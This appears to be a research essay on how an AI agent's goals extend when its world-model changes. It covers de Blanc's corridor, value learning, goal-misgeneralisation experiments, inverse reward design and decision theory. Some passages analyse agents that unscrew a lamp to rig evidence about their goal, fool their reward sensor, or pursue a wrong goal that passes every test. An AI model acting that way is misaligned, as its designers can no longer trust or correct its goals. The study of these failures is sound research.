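De Blanc's agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Suppose it can't adopt a quantum model, but its prior includes every arrangement of classical particles that a program could describe. It could explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that a vast classical machine calculates them and feeds them to its sensors. Its predictions might become excellent. Its goal would still be definite, but it would now concern the temperature of a region in that imagined classical world, which might not contain the room its designers wanted to heat.

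Such an agent wouldn't detect any crisis, and its designers might not either. According to Armstrong, the most dangerous result of an ontological crisis is a utility function that resembles the intended one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice. A completely alien goal might look odd from outside. In the corridor, an agent that values only the fourth cell passes every test its programmer can run while there are four cells, and fails only once there are five.

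## When several extensions fit: choosing one or staying uncertain

The programmer's utilities for the short corridor fit both an agent that wants to be at the right end and one that wants to be in the fourth cell. Smoothness, simplicity or a translation map may favour one of these extensions, but the programmer could still have meant the other. The agent can commit to one extension as its goal, or it can keep a probability for each and let all of them influence what it does.

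### The correct extension as a hidden fact

Staying uncertain between extensions works like merging models. The designer expands each state to specify the correct extension as well as a model and a state of that model. Suppose V₁ gives utility 1 to the right end of the long corridor, V₂ gives utility 1 to its fourth cell, and each gives 0 to every other cell in the long corridor. The nine states of the merged corridor become eighteen, and each has a utility because it specifies which extension applies. For example, the right end, Long 5, has utility 1 if V₁ is correct and 0 if V₂ is correct.

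If nothing the agent does or observes bears on which extension is correct, its expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × [P(V₁) V₁(*s*) + P(V₂) V₂(*s*)],

where *s* ranges over the original nine states. The part in brackets is an ordinary utility function on those states. V₁ and V₂ both agree with the programmer's utilities on the short cells, so their average does too, which makes the average another extension. If V₁ and V₂ are equally probable, long 4 and long 5 are each worth 0.5, and the agent doesn't care which of them it is in.

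An agent that can never learn which extension is correct therefore behaves exactly like one that has committed to the average. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on AI agents with uncertain utility functions, gives an example in which someone flips a quantum coin in a sealed box and then blows up the box. The correct utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. An agent that thinks it can never find out how the coin landed will always act on the utility function 0.5 U₁ + 0.5 U₂.

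So whether the agent commits or stays uncertain matters only if evidence could change the probabilities of the extensions, or the agent does something other than maximise expected utility.

### Value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, defined an agent for the case where evidence is available. He called it a value learner, because it learns an initially unknown utility function and maximises it. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

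Σₕ P(*h* | past, *a*) × Σ_U P(U | *h*) × U(*h*).

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations up to some final time, and each U is a possible utility function over histories. For each possible history, the agent computes how probable each utility function would be given everything it had observed by the end. It then scores the history by averaging the utilities these functions assign to it, weighted by those probabilities.

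It matters whether the agent judges its plans by its current probabilities or by those it will have after further observations. Suppose the agent is in cell 4, knows that the corridor is long, and thinks V₁ and V₂ equally likely. Pressing a button lowers its utility by 0.1 and lights a lamp if the programmer meant the right end. If the agent used its current probabilities, cells 4 and 5 would each be worth 0.5 whatever the lamp did, so pressing the button would only lose 0.1. Under Dewey's formula, a lit lamp makes V₁ certain, so walking to cell 5 is worth 1, and a dark lamp makes V₂ certain, so staying in cell 4 is worth 1. Pressing the button is therefore worth 0.9, against 0.5 for not pressing it.

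This resembles the standard result that an expected utility maximiser never does worse, on average, by getting free information before it acts. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that standard decision theory allows uncertainty about facts but assumes that values are fixed. They extend one version of the theory to cover refinements in values and prove a value-of-information theorem for these refinements.

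But Dewey's inner sum depends only on *h*. If we write W(*h*) for Σ_U P(U | *h*) × U(*h*), the value learner is an agent with the fixed utility function W over histories. A designer who specifies P(U | *h*), the rule for how evidence bears on utility, has also specified W. Dewey's claim that his agents can learn any utility function is therefore conditional on their designers telling them what counts as evidence about it.

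A careless rule can give the agent a reason to tamper with the lamp. Suppose the designer's rule is that V₂ is correct whenever the lamp is dark, and each step slightly reduces the agent's utility. The agent in cell 4 would then benefit from unscrewing the bulb, because a dark lamp makes cell 4 the goal and saves it a step. A rule that treats the lamp as a signal from the programmer doesn't have this flaw. An agent that had unscrewed the bulb would know that the darkness wasn't a signal from the programmer, so V₁ and V₂ would still have probability 1/2 each and cell 4 would still be worth only 0.5.

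### What evidence could bear on it

De Blanc's agent can't learn from its sensor readings which extension is correct. The designer has to add a source of evidence, such as a person's answers to questions, or find a way to treat something the agent already has as evidence.

How much a single answer tells an agent about the other missing utilities depends on how its prior connects them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a theorem assuming that the rewards of different observations are independent. It notes that this makes generalisation impossible, because learning one reward tells the agent nothing about another. It then considers the opposite extreme, in which the designer sorts observations into groups, all observations in a group have the same reward, and the groups' rewards are unconnected. The agent then generalises perfectly within a group but not at all beyond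 it. The paper says rewards are probably never exactly like this.

In the corridor, an agent with five independent utilities would need to ask about all five long cells. If it grouped states by sensor reading, three answers would be enough, but it would also apply the answer about long 5 to the closet that reads "right end". To learn from few answers, the agent needs a prior with strong assumptions about which states belong together. It can't use those answers to check the assumptions unless some of them are about states it thinks it already understands.

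### Agents that learned to go right

Much of the evidence about commitment comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward. The reward the agent sees in training covers only the situations that occur there, much as the programmer's utilities cover only the short corridor. Afterwards the agent does something in new situations, so training has in effect selected an extension, although nobody chose it. (These agents are neural networks that learn how to behave, and researchers infer their goals from what they do.)

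*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward throughout training.

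To find out more exactly what the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Even this simple agent hadn't committed to a single extension, since its actions fit "go right" while its critic's estimates fit "be at the wall".

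In another test, which was a closer analogue of splitting a concept, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had been correct throughout, but it did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The agent needed more variety in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the training program placed cheese within a region of the upper right corner. It kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

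These results don't depend on mistakes in the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity, and shows in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation.

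### How much variety training needs

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a mouse scores between 0 and 1 on each level of a maze game, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 95% of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point on each of the other levels, so its average score is within 0.05 of the best possible. Real training programs don't find the exact optimum, and one that stops within 0.05 of it may produce the corner-seeking mouse.

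Their alternative is to judge a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given level. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has high regret on levels where the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing them. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the best at this game is also within ε of the best under any mixture of the available levels.

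The researchers tested ordinary and regret-based training in three grid worlds, varying the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute. In two of the worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. In the world with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less.

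The weak point was estimating regret, which requires knowing how well the best policy would have done. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it estimated that performance from the agent's own best attempts. When the researchers supplied the true figure, the same adversary was reliable in all three worlds at every share above zero that they tried.

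This method needs a trustworthy reward on the levels where the goals diverge, but de Blanc's agent has no utilities for those states. The idea is still useful to someone who can supply utilities for only a few more states. The most valuable states to add are those where plausible extensions recommend different actions, which are cells 4 and 5 in the long corridor.

### Goals that survive later training

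In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents trained on one goal after another. They trained 12 agents in small mazes to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of each on 8 possible second goals, which gave 108 agents including the originals. Finally, they tested every agent in mazes with two objects, some in colours and shapes it had never seen. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs.

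Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do when it had to choose, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent using the Elo method, which ranks chess players, and left some pairs of objects out of the calculation. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the omitted pairs. A typical agent behaved roughly as if it had a utility for all 24 kinds of object, although it had learned to seek only one or two.

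Those utilities depended on the agent's whole history. An agent still favoured features of its first goal after learning a second, even if the second goal didn't have them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more, and valued the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the gem and the line, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a general rule.

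Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It tracks how training changes a few hidden quantities, and it predicted well even for types of training it hadn't been fitted to. This gives designers some hope of predicting which extension their training will select. Brown and Young chose toy mazes to keep the conditions under control, but they point out that developers also train frontier AI systems in several stages, some intended to shape the system's values.

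### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer who keeps the agent uncertain needs a rule for how probable each extension is. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive one from the fact that a programmer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. In their example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

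The robot in the paper treats Alice's reward function as an observation about what she wants. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. If *w* is the true list of weights and *w̃* the list Alice wrote, the model assumes that

P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward of the routes that *w̃* produces in training).

The number β measures how good Alice is at her job. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to infer probabilities for *w* from *w̃*. No training route crosses lava, so the true weight on lava never affects the expected reward. Every value of that weight therefore keeps its prior probability, and the robot correctly remains uncertain about lava while becoming more confident about grass.

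Likewise, V₁ and V₂ lead to the same behaviour when the corridor has four cells, so the programmer's choice of 0, 0, 0 and 1 supports them equally.

*Inverse Reward Design* shows that uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10 or 10, its average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that shortens the route. The paper's robot therefore plans for the worst case. It samples possible weights from its beliefs and, in the version that worked best, values each square of a route using the sampled weights that make it worst.

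In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The uncertain robot largely avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often crossed it. On maps where some squares looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other, the uncertain robot headed for a target that showed up on both. In a harder version, it had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When Alice defined her reward directly on those measurements, the robot still avoided lava. When she defined it on the output of a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the program had a fair chance of labelling some lava as a target.

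Worst-case planning also has drawbacks. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it makes the robot avoid a novel pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the long corridor, it makes the agent indifferent between all the cells. V₂ gives the right end 0, V₁ gives the fourth cell 0, and both give every other cell 0, so the worst case is 0 everywhere and the agent may as well stay at the left end. An agent that maximised expected utility would at least go to the fourth cell or the right end.

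The worst case also depends on the zero point of each possible reward function, which is usually arbitrary. The following figures show two actions under two sets of weights, before and after subtracting action B's value from both actions' values.

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Action B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Action A, shifted | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 |
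| Action B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift doesn't change what either set of weights recommends, and the average still favours A, but the worst case now favours B. The robot therefore needs a reference point that has the same value under all the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, including the robot's starting position and the typical features of a training route. The training route worked best. They thought this was probably because the test maps were still similar to the training maps.

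Later work has kept the inference and changed other parts of the method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* describes several ways to plan cautiously, including avoiding states whose possible rewards vary widely and comparing each state with a baseline.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumptions behind this inference. The agent must know which reward functions the designer could have chosen from, and how a robot would have behaved under each of them. The true reward function must also be among those the agent considers. If Alice's robot described terrain only by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what she wants.

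### Extrapolating a goal to new levels

Armstrong's response to splintered goals is concept extrapolation, which *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines as extending a concept or learned feature beyond its original scope. The paper calls this value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or reward function. It describes retraining on new data during deployment as essential, so the agent needs some data from the new situation before it can determine what its goal means there.

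In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on the game that Langosco and colleagues had used. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

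A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two hypotheses. For another agent, a person saw one image typical of each hypothesis and picked the right one, which supplied one bit of information. The researchers tested their agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
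| Learns from a person which hypothesis is correct | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent barely beat the one that only moved right, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters. An agent that stayed uncertain did better than the ordinary agent, which had committed to one extension by accident, and an agent that asked one well-chosen question did better still. But the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It had also trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, which may explain part of its gain. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper tests it on only one game.

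CoinRun also suits the prudent agent, because an agent there can often get the coin and then carry on to the end, whereas the agent in the long corridor can't be in two cells at once.

### A common scale for different extensions

The prudent agent's average makes sense only if the two hypotheses measure reward in the same units. If someone multiplied the reward for reaching the end by 100, the agent would skip any coin that made reaching the end even slightly less likely.

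For example, an agent might value an old good and then discover a new one. It thinks the new good is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 10 old goods.

| | If new = 0.1 old | If new = 10 old | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the new good, with the old fixed at 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Value of the old good, with the new fixed at 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |

The probabilities and exchange rates are the same in both rows, but the agent should give up five old goods for one new one in the top row and five new goods for one old one in the bottom row.

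The website Reducing Suffering argues that the answer to one version of this puzzle, whether to help one human or two elephants, depends on the kind of uncertainty.

If a single utility function measures happiness by some physical quantity, and the agent is unsure only how much of it elephants have, the uncertainty is factual and the puzzle disappears. Suppose the human's happiness is known to be 1, and the elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected happiness is then 1.25, so they take priority. But if the agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct, it can multiply either one by 1,000 without changing what that function recommends, and so give either side the higher expected value. Reducing Suffering concludes that expected value calculations can't settle such cases without an arbitrary choice of scale.

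### Fixing the value of what the agent already knows

De Blanc's agent seems to avoid the problem, because an extension must agree with the programmer's utilities. Every extension gives short 1 a utility of 0 and short 4 a utility of 1, which fixes the zero and the unit. Multiplying V₂ by ten would give short 4 a utility of 10, so the result would no longer be an extension. In the example of the two goods, this amounts to fixing the old good at 1.

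*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* defends a similar choice for comparing humans with other animals. It argues that we should fix the value of human welfare, because we understand welfare through our own experience of it, and treat the value of animal welfare as the unknown. A programmer could similarly argue for fixing the utilities in the short corridor, because it was the only corridor they had in mind when they wrote them.

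This is a reasonable convention, but an alien who knew only its own welfare could use the same argument to hold the value of that welfare fixed instead, and would reach the opposite conclusion about whom to help. Fixing the value of the old good also favours whatever the agent understands least. If the new good might be worth 0.01 or 100 old goods, its expected value rises from 5.05 to about 50, even though the agent has learned nothing in the new good's favour. A bound on utilities, such as the one built into de Blanc's translation maps, limits this effect.

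### Giving each hypothesis equal stakes

Another repair is to rescale the hypotheses so that each has the same amount at stake. Ted Lockhart's principle of equity among moral theories does this by giving each theory's best available option the same value, and doing the same for each theory's worst. If the old good and the new good are the only options, the better one under each hypothesis gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the two goods tie.

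Sepielli (2013, *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*) objects that the ranking of two options then depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent could also throw away a hundred old goods, which neither hypothesis recommends. Rescaling utilities to run from this new worst option to the best gives the old good an average of 0.959 and the new good 0.996, so the agent is no longer indifferent and prefers the new good. Sepielli also argues that the principle is arbitrary, can assign inconsistent values, and can recommend a dominated course of action.

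*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book on how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct, devotes a chapter to variance voting.

*Moral Uncertainty* describes a method that scales the theories so that each one's values have the same variance across the options. The method takes account of the middle options as well as the best and worst, but someone still has to decide which options to include and how much weight to give each one.

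Equalising the variances can also conflict with the programmer's utilities. Across the nine states of the merged corridor, V₁ and V₂ each give utility 1 to two states and 0 to seven, so they have the same variance. A third extension that gives utility 1 to short 4, long 4 and long 5 has a higher variance, and equalising it with the others means multiplying its utilities by about 0.88. Short 4 would then be worth 0.88 under the third extension and 1 under the others, even though its value was never in doubt.

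### Uncertainty about value itself

Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that an agent could avoid comparing theories by not using theories at all. Her agent has a *de dicto* concern for value, meaning that it cares about whatever is valuable, under that description. It treats value as a single unknown quantity, like the weight of a parcel. It spreads its probability over hypotheses about how much value things have, and maximises expected value.

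In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) replies that the difficulty isn't specific to theories. An agent might believe that the old good has value 1 and the new one has value 0.1 or 10. Another might believe that the new good has value 1 and the old one has value 10 or 0.1. Both have coherent beliefs about a single quantity, and they agree on every exchange rate, but they choose differently. Each needs a reason for thinking that one good's value is fixed while the other's varies, and Carr's method doesn't supply it. Aboodi still thinks that an agent can use the method in practice.

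For de Blanc's agent, the reason could come from the programmer. If the correct extension is whatever the programmer would have written after thinking about all nine states, then only one table of numbers is correct, and the agent is uncertain about a fact. But this works only if the programmer would have kept the original 0 and 1 while filling in the rest. A programmer who discovered that long corridors mattered far more might have rewritten the whole table on a new scale.

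### Bargaining instead of averaging

Reducing Suffering favours replacing the average with a "moral parliament", in which each utility function has a faction that bargains with the others and spends a share of the available resources on its own projects. The factions don't need a common unit, because each judges a bargain by its own utilities.

In the long corridor, the factions for V₁ and V₂ could agree to spend alternate hours in the fourth cell and at the right end. An agent that maximised the average would see no advantage in this over staying in either cell. But the factions can only bargain if they have something to divide. If the agent could make only one move and then had to stay there for ever, they could do no better than toss a coin.

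## Placing utility on something other than a model's states

Every method so far assigns a utility to each state. A new model adds states, and the designer or the agent has to find utilities for them. The designer might avoid this by attaching utility to something that stays the same when the model changes.

### Scoring the observations

The obvious candidate for placing utility is sensor readings, because every model shares them. Suppose the programmer awards 1 for every step on which the sensor reads "right end" and 0 for every other step. This goal has a definite meaning in a corridor of four, five or six cells, and even in a program that predicts the right readings but contains nothing resembling a cell. De Blanc notes that AIXI, which averages over all computable environments, avoids ontological crises in this way because it only tries to maximise what arrives through its reward channel.

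The corridor agent behaves sensibly at first. After the first "neither", a step right has a 9/22 chance of producing the reading "right end" and a step left has none, so the agent goes right. But it would get the same utility from the closet where its sensor reads "right end", or from a sticker that makes the sensor give that reading forever. De Blanc rejects the approach for similar reasons. Designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. The signal also comes from an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

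People often have goals whose results they never see. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. A utility function that scored only what Alice observes would assign utility to her belief that the donation worked, or to the charity's thank-you letter.

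An agent can turn a goal about hidden states into one about observations by replacing the unknown reward after each history with its expected value. Suppose it has just read "right end" and gives probability 5/9 to short 4 and 4/9 to long 5. If both right ends are worth 1, the history gets a reward of 1. If the long corridor's right end is worth 0 instead, the history gets 5/9. Kosoy shows that this replacement leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. But the agent needs a utility for long 5 before it can calculate the expected reward, so this method can't supply one.

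Scoring the readings directly removes the need to generalise between models, provided the designer can score every reading. That's easy with three readings, but nobody could score every possible camera image by hand, so the designer would have to generalise from some images to others.

### States defined by what they predict

Kosoy keeps utility on hidden facts but restricts which facts can count. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which does some good at each press while the other does nothing. Its sensor gives the same reading whichever button it presses, so it can never learn which one to use, even though no press does permanent damage. Kosoy attributes this problem to defining the reward on states that are only labels in a model. Such a reward is like Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything she could ever observe.

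Kosoy therefore replaces a model's states with "instrumental states", which consist of predictions. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each reading after each action. A two-step instrumental state also specifies which one-step state follows each action and reading. Extending this to infinitely many steps gives the full instrumental state. Two model states correspond to the same instrumental state if they give the same probabilities to future readings under every policy, even if they belong to different models.

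All models with the same actions and readings can therefore share one space. In a plain corridor, an instrumental state is equivalent to the number of steps to each wall. Short 4 is three steps from the left wall and long 5 is four, and both are zero steps from the right wall. The nine states of the merged corridor are nine different points in the space, and a six-cell corridor adds another six. The space also includes the program that stores the agent's past moves instead of its position. That program has no cell 4, but once those moves have taken the agent to the right end, it makes the same predictions as short 4, so it is at the same point.

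Kosoy requires a reward function on this space to be continuous, so states whose predictions agree for long enough must have nearly equal rewards. The function must also be affine, which means that the reward of a 50:50 mixture of two states is the average of their rewards. This is because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states, and the value of a lottery is the average value of its outcomes.

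Being affine is a real restriction. Suppose the agent can press one of two buttons, once, and see whether a lamp lights. There are four kinds of box:

- Box A never lights the lamp.
- Box B always lights it.
- Box C lights it only for the left button.
- Box D lights it only for the right button.

If a coin toss decides between A and B, either button lights the lamp with probability 1/2. The same is true if the toss decides between C and D, so the two mixtures are the same instrumental state, and

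U(A) + U(B) = U(C) + U(D).

A programmer who values A at 0 and both B and C at 1 thereby also values D at 0. Nobody can value B at 1 and the other three at 0, because a single press can't reveal whether both buttons would have worked.

Kosoy proves that the permitted reward functions are exactly those that some experiment can measure. In the experiment, the agent follows a policy that is certain to stop, then calculates a score from what it observed. On average, the score equals the reward of the state the agent started in. The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent shapes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal but ruins the shape, so it keeps the shutter closed most of the time and makes paperclips it can't see.

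In the corridor, each of the following experiments gives a score of 1 if the stated readings occur and 0 otherwise.

| Actions | Readings that score 1 | Short cells worth 1 | Long cells worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | "neither", then "right end" | 4 | 5 |
| left, left | "neither" both times | 4 | 4 and 5 |
| left, left, left | "neither" twice, then "left end" | 4 | 4 |

The top experiment gives the answer de Blanc preferred. It also gives 0 to a sensor stuck on "right end", which would have satisfied an agent that scored its readings directly. But all three experiments are consistent with the programmer's utilities for the short corridor. No equation like the one for the boxes relates the nine corridor states, so the five missing utilities can still be any numbers.

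Kosoy raises the problem of extending a reward from one model to the whole space, but leaves it for future research. She doesn't know whether de Blanc's translation always produces a permitted reward, and sees no reason why it should. (It does in the corridor, where any nine numbers are permitted.) One of her suggestions is to choose the extension that varies least, though there may be several. Another is to prefer the experiment with the shortest program. This improves on the earlier simplicity rules, because an experiment is described only by actions and readings, so renumbering the states can't change it. But it may not settle the choice, because two of the experiments in the table take two steps each and give different results for the fourth cell of the long corridor.

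The restriction also rules out some goals that a designer might want. The sensor reads "right end" in both the closet and the real right end. If a step left from either leads back to the third cell, the agent would predict the same future observations from both places. They are therefore one instrumental state, and no permitted reward can be higher at the real right end than in the closet. Likewise, if nothing the agent could do would ever reveal a person asleep on the floor, its reward can't depend on whether it runs them over.

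Death causes a similar problem. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same special reading forever after it is destroyed, every future in which it is dead is the same instrumental state and has the same reward, so it can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't. Allowing several "dead" states with different rewards would fix this, but would bring back rewards that no experiment can measure, and with them the problem of the two buttons. Kosoy thinks that an outside adviser who knows about such dangers might make learning possible again.

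The designer generalises the agent's goal when deciding which experiment captures it. After that, the agent never has to extend the goal to any model, even one that nobody has thought of.

### Utilities for events

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which utility attaches to events, such as "the agent is at the right end", without requiring a complete description of the world. If *A* and *B* can't both be true,

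V(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) V(*A*) + P(*B*) V(*B*)] / [P(*A*) + P(*B*)].

An event's utility is thus the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999) calls this expected news value, since it measures how much the agent would welcome learning that the event is true. Actions are events too, so the agent compares "I step left" with "I step right" in the same way.

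The programmer can now give "at the right end" a utility of 1 and "elsewhere in the corridor" a utility of 0, without specifying the number of cells. After the first "neither", the agent values a step right at 9/22, as it did under translation.

Suppose the agent reaches a right end and then distinguishes two possibilities, with probability 5/9 for the short corridor and 4/9 for the long one. If *x* and *y* are the utilities of the two right ends, Jeffrey's rule requires

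(5/9)*x* + (4/9)*y* = 1.

Colthurst's condition on averages was similar but gave every new state equal weight. As with Dietrich's "classical" agent, many pairs of numbers satisfy the equation, but these pairs give different results when the agent learns more.

| Short right end | Long right end | "At the right end" now | If the long corridor's probability rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
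| 1.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.03 |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | −3.1 |

In the last row, an agent that was pleased to be at the right end comes to regret it, although its utilities for the two kinds of right end haven't changed. The utility of a broad event changes with the agent's beliefs about the details.

If the programmer also fixes the utility of the short right end at 1, then by the equation the long right end must be 1 as well, provided the original 1 was meant to cover long corridors. But a programmer who was certain that there were four cells gave the long corridor probability 0, so its right end had no weight in the average. Joyce points out, in discussing actions that an agent is sure it won't perform, that Jeffrey's formula leaves the utility of an event with probability 0 undefined. Joyce recommends a more general kind of conditional probability that is defined even then. That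 would let the long right end have a utility, but wouldn't determine what it is.

### Doing without complete worlds

Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". In this view, each possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, and a computable function assigns it a utility. If an agent values beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

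Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so he gives neither priority. There need not be any complete worlds, because it may always be possible to add another detail to an event. Jeffrey's theory allows this, and the theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for it requires it. Joyce lists only two structural assumptions in the theorem, that there are no smallest events and that the agent can compare any two events. A comment on *probability is real and value is complex*, a post about the same theory, gives a practical reason for preferring events, namely that people can compare them fairly easily but can hardly compare descriptions of entire worlds.

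This would make de Blanc's crisis less sudden. Discovering the fifth cell would add events to the agent's list without removing "at the right end", so the agent could keep using its utility for that event while it worked out the values of the parts.

Demski's main example is a button that the agent can press on any day. Pressing it once is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. To compute the utility of a complete history, a program would have to search for the day when the agent presses the button. In a history where the agent never presses it, the search never ends, so no program can compute this function on all histories.

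The agent can still work with the expected value. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After a second such day the figures are 1/5 and −6. Each update takes a simple calculation, and the agent never has to examine an infinite history. (It would do best to press the button at once.)

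Demski would go further and drop the utility function entirely. The agent would keep a set of expectations and could revise them in any way that didn't let others easily exploit them with a series of bets. He admits that such an agent could put off pressing a button forever if it gained something by waiting, while always believing that it would press the button eventually. Its designers might strongly object to that.

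Ben Pace wrote in his review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the essay changed his basic picture of rationality, because he had been starting from the universe instead of from the agent's experience. In her review, Kosoy agrees that the problem of changing models is real but thinks that Jeffrey's theory gives only a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change the propositions' utilities, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. She also denies that a solution requires giving up utility functions. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them but replaces ordinary expected values with a more general kind, though she acknowledges that it has caveats.

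Kosoy also doubts that the button example generalises. Suppose that, before day 1, coin tosses select a random computer program, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program stops after *n* steps. The probability of any finite run of days is computable, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The expected utility is then uncomputable too, so moving from histories to events doesn't help. Demski later explained that he had combined three separate points for illustration: beliefs can apply directly to events, utilities can too, and uncomputable utilities seem less strange once they do.

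Kosoy's criticism about language seems the most important one for de Blanc's agent. As with Hibbard's descriptions of goals, the programmer's wording determines which cell of the long corridor the agent heads for. Jeffrey's theory makes the agent's utilities consistent with one another, but the programmer's choice of events determines how they generalise.

### Consequences that are uncertain acts

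Leonard Savage's theory attaches utility to definite consequences, but Savage doubted that people ever describe consequences completely. *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000), a commentary in Japanese, works through the section of Savage's 1954 book that discusses this. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. How much a car is worth to Jones depends on things he is uncertain about, even though the three options look like sure things. The convertible is fragile, and is worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. He wouldn't want either car if illness in the family was about to leave him short of money, but he would be glad to have one if he feared high inflation.

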